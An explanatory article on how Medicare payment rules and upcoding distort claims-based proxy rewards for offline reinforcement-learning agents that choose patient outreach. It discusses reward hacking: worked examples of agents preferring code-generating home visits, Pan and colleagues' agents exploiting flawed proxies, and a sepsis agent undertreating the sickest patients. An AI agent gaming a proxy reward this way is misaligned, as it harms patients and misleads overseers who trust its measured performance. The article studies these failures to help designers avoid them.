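# How health care payment rules shape the rewards used to train decision agents

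## Payment rules, claims data and reward functions

Some health care organizations train software agents to choose which patients a nurse should call, what care to recommend, or when to pass a case to a doctor. Such an agent learns from the records of earlier patients to maximize a number called its reward. Designers often compute the reward from administrative data, such as the claims, diagnosis codes, enrollment files and quality reports that doctors' offices, hospitals and insurers keep for billing and management. These organizations earn more or less depending on what the records contain. Payment rules can therefore shape what an agent learns to do for patients, even though nobody wrote them into its code.

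Much of the evidence comes from the United States, especially from Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the program, and the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) reviews its payment rules for Congress.

### What each payment rule rewards

The simplest payment rule is fee-for-service, which Medicare has used since 1966 and which pays separately for each service. According to MedPAC's *Improving payment incentives in Medicare* (2026), the clinician's share is $165 for a colonoscopy and $1,162 for a hip replacement and its follow-up visits. Fee-for-service rewards clinicians for providing more services, especially those whose payment far exceeds the cost of providing one more. For example, Medicare sets the price of a scan to cover its average cost, including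 the machine, but once a clinic owns the machine, another scan costs little and the clinic keeps the difference. One advantage of paying for each service is that doctors have less reason to turn away very sick patients.

Medicare bundles the services in a hospital stay into a single payment. It assigns each stay to a diagnosis-related group based on the patient's diagnoses and procedures, and pays a set amount for that group. MedPAC considers this a limited restraint on the incentive to provide more services. The system rewards hospitals for keeping the costs of a stay low and for recording complications that move the stay into a higher-paid group.

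A managed care plan receives a fixed sum per member and manages that member's care, so it keeps more money when members use fewer services. One large American example is Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, which covers 35.5 million people, 55 percent of those eligible (MedPAC, 2026). A flat sum would also reward plans for avoiding sick people, so Medicare uses risk adjustment, paying more for members whose age, diagnoses and similar facts predict higher costs. Risk adjustment creates another incentive, because a plan earns more when its members' records show more illness.

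Shared savings keeps fee-for-service in place and adds a yearly settlement. Clinicians form a group called an accountable care organization, and Medicare compares its spending on the group's patients with a target. The group receives a bonus if spending is below the target and may owe a penalty if it is above. This rewards lower spending, but a higher target helps the group just as much, and in the largest program of this type, rising risk scores can raise the target by up to 3 percent.

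Finally, quality bonuses reward scores on chosen measures. Medicare Advantage plans with high star ratings get better payment terms, worth about $16 billion in 2026 according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). In the same report, MedPAC doubts that the ratings give members much information about the care they can expect.

Several of these rules can bear on one patient at once. Many Medicare Advantage plans, paid per member, pay their doctors per service.

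### From one visit to a monthly payment

CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024) calculates the risk score of a hypothetical 74-year-old man who lives at home, has both Medicare and full benefits from Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), and has diabetes, heart failure and a recent heart attack. Suppose he belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan and sees his doctor in October 2026 about a cough. The visit is invented for this example, but the codes and weights come from CMS.

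The doctor examines him and writes in the note that he has heart failure. The doctor or a coder in the practice translates the note into codes from a list of about 74,000: I50.9 for unspecified heart failure and R05 for the cough. The billing office puts these on a claim with a procedure code for the visit and sends it to the plan. If the plan pays by the service, the practice's fee depends mainly on the procedure code. The plan pays the fee and forwards a record of the encounter to CMS.

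CMS then counts the diagnosis only if it comes from a face-to-face visit with an eligible type of provider and the medical record supports it. For payments in 2027, CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) also excludes diagnoses from audio-only calls and most diagnoses that a plan adds by rereading charts without linking them to a visit.

Next, CMS groups the surviving codes into 266 condition categories, of which 115 affect payment. The cough falls in one that does not. Within a family of related diseases only the most severe counts, so the man's heart attack cancels his unstable angina. The rest is addition:

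- 0.626 for being a man aged 70 to 74
- 0.186 for diabetes with chronic complications
- 0.406 for heart failure
- 0.493 for the heart attack
- 0.183 for having diabetes and heart failure together

The total score is 1.894, compared with 1 for the average person in traditional Medicare. Heart failure counts twice, once alone and once in combination with diabetes. If no one had coded heart failure that year, the score would be 1.305.

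For 2027, CMS then divides the score by 1.079 to offset the general drift of scores over time, and reduces the result by 5.90 percent because Medicare Advantage plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. These corrections turn 1.894 into 1.652 and 1.305 into 1.138. CMS multiplies the corrected score by a base rate. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2025) explains that the base rate is the plan's bid for covering an average person, provided the bid does not exceed a benchmark that CMS sets for the county. With an invented base rate of $1,000 a month, the plan receives $1,652 for this man with the heart failure code and $1,138 without it. The code adds $514 a month, or about $6,160 over the year. It also raises the plan's rebate, a further payment that the plan must spend on extra benefits, which attract members.

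| Entry | Who makes it | Who gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | Doctor | The patient and the next clinician; it also backs up every later code |
| Diagnosis code | Doctor or practice coder | Mainly the plan, unless its contract shares the gain with the practice |
| Procedure code and claim | Practice billing office | The practice, which collects its fee |
| Encounter record | Plan | The plan, through next year's risk score |
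| Risk score and payment | CMS | The plan, and its members through extra benefits |

If the man does have heart failure, the extra money does what Congress intended, since his care will probably cost more. But the formula uses the diagnosis code, which is the only way CMS knows about the disease. Diagnoses from 2026 set payments for 2027, so someone must record the heart failure again in 2027 for it to count toward the plan's payment in 2028. A missing code may mean that the disease went away, or only that nobody recorded it. Coding intensity, the number and severity of recorded diagnoses among equally healthy patients, is one of the two main reasons MedPAC expects Medicare to spend 14 percent more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would have spent on them in the traditional program.

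### An agent that chooses whom to contact

A care-outreach agent learns from records like this man's. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the work such an agent would assist. Community health workers, nurses and social care staff look after Medicaid members with complex needs. Each week they decide whom to contact, how, and when to follow up, and there are never enough of them to reach everyone.

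Four terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, describe the job. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) defines them formally. The *state* is the information the agent has at the start of the week: a member's age, recorded diagnoses, recent emergency visits and earlier contacts. The *action* is what the team does. Basu and colleagues use nine actions, including a text message, help with benefits, a home visit and doing nothing. The agent receives a *reward* after each action, a single number that Basu and colleagues make negative when an adverse event follows and zero otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability.

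The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is this week's reward, r₁ is next week's, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of γ can change who gets a visit. Suppose the team has one home visit left for two invented patients, and the agent loses one point for each emergency visit. Visiting Ms. A would cut her chance of an emergency this week from 30 to 25 percent, a gain of 0.05. Visiting Mr. B would do nothing this week but would cut his chance of an emergency eight weeks from now from 40 to 20 percent, a gain of 0.20 × γ⁸. That gain is about 0.13 if γ is 0.95, so the agent sends the nurse to Mr. B, but only about 0.03 if γ is 0.80, so Ms. A gets the visit. *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health* (2023), which studies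 outreach to help patients keep up their treatment, also warns that the best action for today may not be the best over time.

MedPAC cites a finding that about half of Medicare Advantage members voluntarily leave their plan within five years, which weakens a plan's reason to pay for prevention. A plan that chose the discount factor γ to match its own finances would presumably choose a lower value than its members would want.

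The agent does not know the percentages in the example. It has to estimate them, and a common method is to learn a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a: the return to expect from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each logged week supplies a state, an action, a reward r and the next state s′, and training pulls Q(s, a) toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

that is, this week's reward plus the discounted value of the best action a′ available next week. Over many passes through the data, an emergency visit in March lowers the value of choices made in January. An error in r travels back the same way.

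Basu and colleagues' own method is more cautious. It estimates the risk of harm in each state, sets aside the riskiest states, and learns which actions staff tended to choose in the rest. The reward still matters because it defines what counts as harm.

### Why offline, and why claims

In a game, a reinforcement learning agent can try bad moves without harming anyone, but an outreach agent that experimented this way would sometimes leave a sick person without outreach to see what happened. Riachi and colleagues call testing policies on patients infeasible or even unethical in many cases, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a standard tutorial, holds that safety largely rules out online exploration in health care. Experimenting can also be impractical. In *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health*, an algorithm that learned by experimenting could not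 gather enough data on a small outreach budget to improve its policy, even with a head start from about half of the existing data. Designers therefore mostly use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from logged past decisions without trying new actions during training. *Test-Time Learning and Inference-Time Deliberation for Efficiency-First Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this constraint as a fixed condition of care coordination.

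An agent trained on past records can learn only about actions that someone took. Riachi and colleagues describe an intensive care case in which researchers trained an agent to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and penalized it for high scores on a scale of organ failure. The agent learned to recommend less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, doctors had treated those patients aggressively and their scores had stayed high, so aggressive treatment looked bad. Hardly any records showed what happens to such patients without it. Designers do not want to deploy an untested agent to catch mistakes like this, so they rely on off-policy evaluation, which uses the same kind of records to estimate how the agent's policy would have performed if it had made the decisions.

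Offline learning needs a lot of logged data, and claims provide it. CMS used data on 29.3 million people in traditional Medicare to fit the risk model that scored the 74-year-old man. By comparison, MIMIC-III, an intensive care dataset used in much published work on treatment agents, holds about 60,000 records. Claims cost little to reuse because practices already file them to get paid. They also cover a patient's care across providers, unlike a single hospital's records. But claims data have gaps, and MedPAC finds that the encounter records Medicare Advantage plans submit are incomplete.

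Claims data do not measure patients' health. A claim records a service and the diagnosis that went with it, but not whether the patient can climb the stairs, is in pain, or feels better than last month. Few organizations routinely measure such things for everyone they serve. A member with no claims may be well, or may have failed to get an appointment. The designer mainly wants to improve patients' health, but the agent maximizes a proxy reward, a number computed from the available data. For example, *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) subtracts from the reward for unplanned emergency visits and hospital admissions.

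Any such proxy will differ from the true objective somewhere, often because of ordinary errors such as a mistyped code or a late claim. These errors would occur under almost any payment rule. Others exist because of the rule, such as a heart failure code that someone looked for because it was worth $514 a month. Payment-driven error is the part of the gap between the proxy reward and the true objective that would change if the payment rule changed.

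For that error to affect a patient, it has to pass along a path:

payment rule → recorded data → proxy reward → learned policy → new records

An agent that sends a nurse to the man's home creates an occasion to record his heart failure again, and that code can enter both the plan's next payment and the agent's next training set. But the error can also disappear before it reaches the agent. A reward that counts only emergency visits doesn't use diagnosis codes directly, though they may still reach the agent through the state, where a heavily coded member looks sicker than an equally ill member whose doctor recorded less.

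## When an error in the reward changes what the agent learns

An error in the reward does not always reach the policy. It matters only if it changes how policies rank by expected return. To see which errors do that, write the proxy reward for one week as

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + e(s, a, s′)

Here r is the true reward and e is the payment-driven error. As before, s is this week's state, a is the action and s′ is next week's state. Ordinary mistakes add a third term, which we set aside for now. Nobody can compute r from claims, but the equation still helps separate harmful errors from harmless ones.

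Write J(π) for the expected discounted sum of true rewards under a policy π, and E(π) for the same sum of errors. The proxy return of π then exceeds that of another policy π′ by

[J(π) − J(π′)] + [E(π) − E(π′)]

An error in the reward reverses the ranking of two policies if it favors the worse one by more than the true difference between them. Even a small error can do this if that difference is smaller still. An error that is equal under both policies doesn't change their ranking, however large it is.

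### A constant error

Suppose a health plan trains its agent on the plan's own margin, which includes a fixed payment per member. The payment adds the same amount c to every week's reward. If each member stays exactly n weeks, the discounted errors add up to c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) under every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change.

But members switch plans, die or finish a program, and c is added only for the weeks they stay. Suppose an outreach program discharges people once they no longer need it, and rewards aren't discounted. One policy brings a benefit worth 10 points and discharges the member after 10 weeks. Another brings a benefit worth 6 points and keeps the member for 20 weeks. If c is 1 point a week, the better policy scores 20 and the worse one scores 26.

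In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this problem in software that learns by imitating an expert. In their smallest example, which has two ordinary states and a goal, the expert goes straight to the goal. The software's learned reward is never negative, so extra steps can only add to the total. By their figures, the direct route earns about 0.77, and a route that doubles back once before finishing earns about 1.06. A reward that is always negative pushes the agent to finish early instead. *DERAIL* (2020) turned the example into two test tasks, one with every reward at +1 and the other at −1, to expose software that favors longer or shorter routes.

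The same thing can happen without any payment in the reward. Basu and colleagues' reward, for example, is never above zero. If the training software assigns zero to every week after a member leaves, losing a sick member scores as well as keeping that member perfectly healthy. Kostrikov and colleagues address this problem by learning a value for the time after an episode ends instead of assuming it is zero. In a health plan, someone would have to decide what a member's weeks outside the plan are worth.

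### Errors that cancel over time

Some errors change from week to week and still leave the ranking alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied designers who add hints to a reward to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. They proved that a designer can safely add any term of the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ (phi), the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. The reason is a cancellation. In the first week the term adds γΦ(s₁). In the second week it subtracts Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into γΦ(s₁). Over n weeks everything cancels except the two ends:

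γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

No policy can change the starting state s₀. If the weeks go on forever and Φ stays bounded, the discounted value of Φ in later weeks approaches zero because γ is below 1. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that the total reward shifts by the same amount for every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

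The theorem's converse also holds. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other added term can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know something about the environment that makes the term safe. Klassen illustrates the danger with a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point. A potential-based reward would have subtracted, as the agent rode away, what it had added as the agent approached the goal. A reward that adds value for each recorded diagnosis, and subtracts nothing when the diagnosis lapses at the end of the year, has the same defect, because the agent can earn it for the same heart failure every year.

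*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, notes that giving a milestone bonus only once stops the agent from accumulating it repeatedly but can still change which course of events scores best.

Training software usually cuts experience into episodes of limited length, so the final state sₙ depends on the policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally removes the potential added by the step before it, but no later step removes the potential added by the last one. The standard fix, which *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits to Grześ, is to set Φ to zero in every state where an episode can end.

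### A reward for lowering the risk score

Designers of health care agents may well want to reward a fall in a patient's risk score, and one Medicaid study, which a later section takes up, put a risk-score term in its reward. Call the score ρ(s), and let the term be k(ρ(s) − ρ(s′)), where k sets how much a point is worth. The term pays when the score drops and charges the same amount when it rises, so it seems safe from the bicycle problem. It almost fits the safe form with Φ = −kρ. But that potential would give

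γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = k(ρ(s) − γρ(s′))

and the designer's version has no γ. Subtracting the safe term from the actual one leaves a remainder each week:

k(ρ(s) − ρ(s′)) − k(ρ(s) − γρ(s′)) = −k(1 − γ)ρ(s′)

The safe part leaves its two ends, kρ(s₀) and −kγⁿρ(sₙ). Over n weeks the whole term therefore adds up to

kρ(s₀) − kγⁿρ(sₙ) − k(1 − γ)[ρ(s₁) + γρ(s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ρ(sₙ)]

The weekly remainder penalizes the agent for a high recorded score, and the end-of-episode term penalizes it for finishing with one. The weights on the later scores add up to 1, so the agent's return is k times the difference between the starting score and a weighted average of the later scores. With γ at 0.99 and a 52-week episode, the end-of-episode term accounts for about 59 percent of that weight, and the weekly penalties account for the rest. With γ at 0.95, the end-of-episode term accounts for only about 7 percent.

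A lower recorded score can mean better health or an unrecorded illness. The 74-year-old man in the previous section scored 1.894 with his heart failure code and 1.305 without it. An agent rewarded for low scores would earn more by steering him away from any visit where a doctor might record the disease. His plan wants the opposite, but the payment rule still makes the error worse, because the more thoroughly a plan codes, the more a visit raises the score and lowers the agent's reward.

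The problem is worse when members leave the plan. Suppose the software gives a score of zero to anyone who has left, k is 1, and the man's score stays at 1.894 while he is a member. The agent then receives a reward of zero in each week he stays and 1.894 in the week he leaves. With γ at 0.99, that reward is worth 1.894 if he leaves in the first week but only about 1.13 if he leaves in week 52. Setting the final score to zero removes the end-of-episode term, as Grześ's repair is meant to do, but the weekly penalty continues until he leaves.

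Putting the missing γ back solves both problems. With the zero at the end, the term then adds up to kρ(s₀) whatever the team does, so it no longer affects which policy is best and can at most help the agent learn faster. A designer who wants the agent to reduce illness therefore has to put illness into the main reward, using a measure that coding can't change.

The cancellation also requires consistent scores. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that a potential can change during training only if the number added when the agent arrives in a state is also the number subtracted when the agent leaves it. If CMS revised its weights in January, and the reward added a member's December score under the old formula but subtracted it under the new one, the two amounts would not cancel, and the difference would depend on the member's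 diagnoses.

The reward for a sepsis agent built by Peng and colleagues had this flaw. As Riachi and colleagues describe it, the reward was the fall in a patient's predicted log-odds of death from one step to the next, without the discount factor. Riachi and colleagues also point out that the predictions came from patients treated by their doctors and might not hold for patients treated by the agent.

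### An error that reverses two actions

Reward errors do the most direct damage when they differ between actions. Suppose a group of clinicians trains an agent on savings, computed as expected cost minus actual cost, much as shared savings programs compare spending with a target. Expected cost depends on the member's risk score. The agent can either send a nurse to the member's home, where the nurse also records diagnoses, or ask a pharmacist to manage the member's medicines. The true reward is the money actually saved, a rough stand-in for better health. The figures below are invented.

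| Action | Change in expected cost | Change in actual cost | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home visit | +$100 | −$20 | 120 | 20 |
| Medication management | None | −$50 | 50 | 50 |

The agent sends the nurse, and the group gives up $30 of real savings. If the visit raised expected cost by some other amount g, it would score 20 + g, so the agent would choose it whenever this coding gain exceeded $30. With only these two actions, the group loses the same $30 whether the gain is $31 or $1,000.

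The nurse's diagnoses may all be correct. Perhaps the member's expected cost was $100 too low before the visit, and the visit corrected it. The reward is still wrong because it counts the correction as a saving.

A limit on what the payer will credit helps only if the designer includes it in the reward. Once a shared savings group's risk scores have raised its target by the full 3 percent, another code gains the group nothing. With the capped target in the reward, medication management again scores higher. If the designer computed expected cost from uncapped risk scores, the agent would keep sending nurses to find codes that no longer increase the group's payment.

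### What economists knew about paying for measured work

Economists studied the same reversal in people long before anyone trained an outreach agent. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop fostering curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of whatever the test covered.

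In their model an employer wants effort on several tasks but can measure only some of them. A worker chooses how much effort to put into each, and the wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate times measured performance. For two tasks, with only the first measured, and a worker who doesn't mind risk, their formula for the best bonus rate reduces to

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ and B₂ are how much a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer, and d is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose an hour spent documenting diagnoses is worth $60, an hour spent talking through a patient's problems is worth $100, and each extra hour of documentation reduces talking by half an hour. The best bonus is then $60 − 0.5 × $100 = $10 an hour, below the $60 that documentation is worth on its own. If each extra hour of documentation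 displaced a full hour of talking, the formula would give −$40.

They also prove that a fixed wage with no bonus can be best, even when a good measure of one task exists. The proof assumes that the unmeasured task is essential and that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. That may be true of many nurses, but not of a reinforcement learning agent, which learns nothing useful from a reward that is the same for every action. They also suggest restricting what the worker may do when performance is hard to measure, which is probably the closest substitute for a fixed wage when the worker is software. For example, an agent could schedule reminder calls while staff decide who gets a home visit.

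Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, considers a worker whose pay depends on something other than the employer's real objective. Such contracts generally fall short of the ideal even if the worker is indifferent to risk, by an amount that depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe Baker's measures as imperfect proxies for marginal product, meaning what a little more effort produces. In the home-visit example, recorded savings might track real savings well across thousands of members, because sick people cost so much more than healthy ones, and still not change as real savings do when the team acts.

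Both papers are theories about people, so they apply most directly to how payment rules affect what a doctor or coder writes in the record. Applying them to software is an inference. The agent's designer does face the same problem as the employer, but it is harder because the people who wrote the measure were themselves responding to payment.

### More data and more choice

More data reduces only the random error in the reward. If the measured savings from each action vary between members with a standard deviation of $200, averaging over 100 members reduces the typical random error to $20, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to $2. But every home visit adds the $100 coding gain, so the gain stays in the average no matter how many visits are recorded.

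In the home-visit example, more data makes the agent more likely to make the wrong choice, the home visit. If the agent picks whichever action has the higher average and the random errors are roughly normal, it picks the home visit about 69 percent of the time with four records of each action, about 89 percent with 25 records of each, and practically 100 percent with 400. An evaluation on new claims would confirm the choice, because those claims contain the same coding gain.

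Random errors also make the agent overestimate the value of the action it chooses, and the overestimate grows with the number of actions. Suppose Basu and colleagues' nine actions are all equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $20. The largest of the nine errors averages about 1.5 standard deviations, so the chosen action looks about $30 better than it is. The figure would be about $11 with two actions and about $39 with the 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses in the sepsis studies. Training repeats this selection at every step, because each week's target includes the estimated value of the action that looks best the following week.

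More data shrinks random errors in the estimated rewards, but not errors caused by payment rules. The agent favors actions whose rewards are overestimated for either reason, and each new action adds another chance of a large payment-driven error. If a designer splits "home visit" into a social call, a medication check and a full health assessment, the agent can find the version that yields the most codes used for payment.

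In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID response, insulin dosing and an Atari game, then scored them on the true rewards. As the agents grew larger, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller agents let cars merge onto a highway, but larger ones stopped the merging cars altogether, which kept the highway fast and left drivers stuck on the ramp.

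In most cases the proxies correlated positively with the true rewards, even in the trained agents' behavior, so they were not obviously bad. Four of the nine did no harm, including one that put too little weight on health in the COVID simulation.

In the insulin case, the proxy was a patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger agents lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure from the point of view of a patient who can't afford the insulin. An insurer might agree, but a patient with full coverage might call it a success, so whether it is a failure depends on whose objective counts as the true one. The experiments test only the link from proxy reward to learned policy, and the researchers wrote the flaws in the proxies by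 hand instead of taking them from a payment system.

### When does an error count as reward hacking?

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent does well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

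J(π) < J(π′) and Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′)

Moving from π′ to π raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The policies "always visit" and "always manage medication" are an example of such a pair.

Leaving something out of a reward doesn't always make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. If the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never scores one set of rooms higher than another that is truly worth more. If it counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms together, even though those two are truly worth more.

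That robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but some policies can choose at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that once such policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The home-visit example shows why. If the coding gain shrinks to $3 and the agent can also make a phone call that truly saves $25 and generates no codes, the proxy scores are 23 for the visit, 25 for the call and 50 for medication management, which is the correct order. But a policy that sends a nurse 90 percent of the time and manages medication the other 10 percent truly saves $23 on average, less than always calling, and scores 25.70 on the proxy, more than always calling.

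By this definition, even a $3 error makes the reward hackable, although an agent that maximized that reward would still choose medication management, the best action. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. Almost any reward computed from claims would count as hackable, so the definition is a poor way to tell a serious payment-driven error from a trivial one.

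Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) give a more practical definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. It starts from a base policy, which for an outreach agent could be what staff do now. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Hacking occurs when the policy that maximizes the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition and notes that it is less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

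Whether the agent counts as hacking its reward now depends on current practice. The $100 coding gain example shows this, assuming that recorded and real savings correlate across the staff's past decisions. If staff split their time evenly between home visits and medication management, they save $35 per member on average. An agent that always sends a nurse saves only $20, which counts as hacking. If staff had only been sending text messages that saved $5, the same agent would quadruple the savings and pass the test. It would still save $30 less per member than medication management because of how the payer counts diagnoses.

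## Upcoding and rewards built on diagnosis codes

The $100 coding gain in the home-visit example is hypothetical. Real gains are hard to measure because a record doesn't show what the doctor would have written under another payment rule. Economists get around this by studying cases where the payment changed without any apparent change in the patients.

### Codes that moved with prices

*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) studies a change that Medicare made in 1988. Many diagnosis-related groups came in pairs, with a higher price for patients who had complications. Until then, Medicare had also paid the higher price for patients aged 70 or over who had no complications. When it dropped the age rule, healthier older patients left the higher-priced groups, the average cost of those groups rose, and Medicare raised their prices to match. This changed the extra payment for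 a complication in patients under 70 without changing what counted as one.

Hospitals responded by moving patients into the groups whose prices had risen most, and for-profit hospitals did so more than others. The shift cost Medicare an estimated $330 million to $425 million a year. Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more of these patients or treated them more intensively. An agent trained on records from before and after 1988 would therefore learn from data in which recorded diagnoses became more severe while care changed little.

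Medicare later replaced the pairs with groups of up to three severity levels. In *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024) examined nearly 38 million discharge records from 553 hospitals in five states to measure how often hospitals used the top level. Between 2011 and 2019, top-level stays rose 41 percent, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents. The average length of stay across all levels remained 4.9 days.

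Patients might have been sicker, so the researchers fitted a model that predicted the top level from a patient's age, sex, race, insurer, earlier illnesses, length of stay and hospital. They applied the early-year model to later patients, refitting it once when hospitals switched to a new list of codes. It predicted a 13 percent rise, to 19.4 per 1,000. The other two-thirds of the growth may come from coding, and the researchers associate it with $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019.

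They call this an upper bound because discharge records leave out much of what makes a patient sick. But the bound could be too low, because the model takes earlier illnesses from the same kind of record. If hospitals had also begun to list those illnesses more thoroughly, the model would have counted the fuller lists as sicker patients and underestimated the coding effect.

The diagnoses that hospitals record can change quickly. Hospitals put the code for "acute on chronic diastolic heart failure" on 2.7 percent of heart failure stays in 2016 and 20.6 percent by 2019. The condition can't have become that much more common in three years, but doctors may have begun to name it where they used to leave the type of heart failure unspecified.

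Upcoding in Medicare Advantage is hard to measure because people choose their plans, so members may differ from everyone else before any plan records their diagnoses. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, dealt with this by looking at whole counties. Suppose 1,000 people in a county have an average risk score of 1.00, and 200 healthier ones, who average 0.80, join private plans. The average among those who stay behind rises to 1.05, but the county's average is still 1.00 because moving people between programs doesn't change it. If the plans then record more illness and their members' average score rises to 0.88, the county's average rises to about 1.02.

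Counties' average risk scores rose with private enrollment. According to MedPAC's summary, scores rose about 6 percent faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after a person joined a private plan, and about 2 percent faster in the second. Geruso and Layton also found more intense coding where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated, which suggests that insurers otherwise struggle to get doctors to code the way they want.

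A newer working paper by Meyers and colleagues (2025), whose results MedPAC reports, points the same way. It followed patients whose primary care doctor joined a corporate practice. Such practices often receive a share of the plan's revenue, so an extra diagnosis can bring money to both the practice and the plan. The Medicare Advantage patients' risk scores were 25 percent higher after two years and 35 percent higher after five. The patients didn't use more care, and risk scores computed from their prescriptions didn't rise. This comparison is probably the most useful one for someone designing a reward, because it covers two measures of illness in the same patients, only one of which brings in money.

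### False codes and fuller records

Payment can influence which codes are recorded even when those codes are accurate. Upcoding, in the strict sense, means recording diagnoses or severity that the patient's condition doesn't justify. Crespin and colleagues use the word for any systematic shift toward higher severity, accurate or not, and their data can't be used to distinguish accurate shifts from inaccurate ones.

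*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the health policy organization KFF, gives an example of an added diagnosis that is accurate. A hypothetical Mr. Smith has diabetes and heart failure, and his plan receives $10,943 a year for him. The plan then reviews his chart and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, which raises the payment by 18 percent, to $12,911. In traditional Medicare, his doctor would have had little reason to record the obesity.

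Federal auditors look for the other kind by checking submitted codes against medical records. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services released audits of HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, run by the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* that the plans had overcharged the government by almost $180 million over two years.

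In an earlier audit, of Humana's Louisiana business, medical records did not support the diagnosis in 218 of 240 sampled cases, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Humana received $10.5M in Medicare Advantage overpayments, OIG audit finds*. Overpayments in the sample alone totaled $553,049. Many of the errors involved a condition in the patient's medical history, so an old stroke, for example, could appear as a new one.

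That is a 91 percent error rate, but it is a poor estimate of the rate for codes in general. The auditors deliberately chose diagnoses, such as acute stroke and heart attack, that carry a higher risk of miscoding, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes*.

Audits also can't find codes like Mr. Smith's, because his chart supports the diagnosis. MedPAC therefore treats audit findings separately from coding intensity. A supported code adds to coding intensity if doctors in traditional Medicare would not have recorded it, while an unsupported code adds nothing if those doctors make the same mistake just as often. Nobody knows how much unsupported coding and coding intensity overlap.

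MedPAC describes a study by Oseran and colleagues (2025) that used lab results and medical records to see who was actually ill. Diabetes was more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, but obesity, high blood pressure, high blood fats and chronic kidney disease were not. However, another study found that obesity was recorded 96 percent more often among Medicare Advantage members in the data used to set payment, and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more often. So real illness probably explains little of the gap for these two conditions. The comparison doesn't show whether private plans record too much obesity or doctors in traditional Medicare record too little, and both are likely to some degree.

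The severity of a disease is easier to overstate than its presence. MedPAC found that Medicare Advantage plans recorded uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes with complications far more often. CMS has since given all three of its diabetes categories the same payment weight, so the pattern should now fade if payment caused it.

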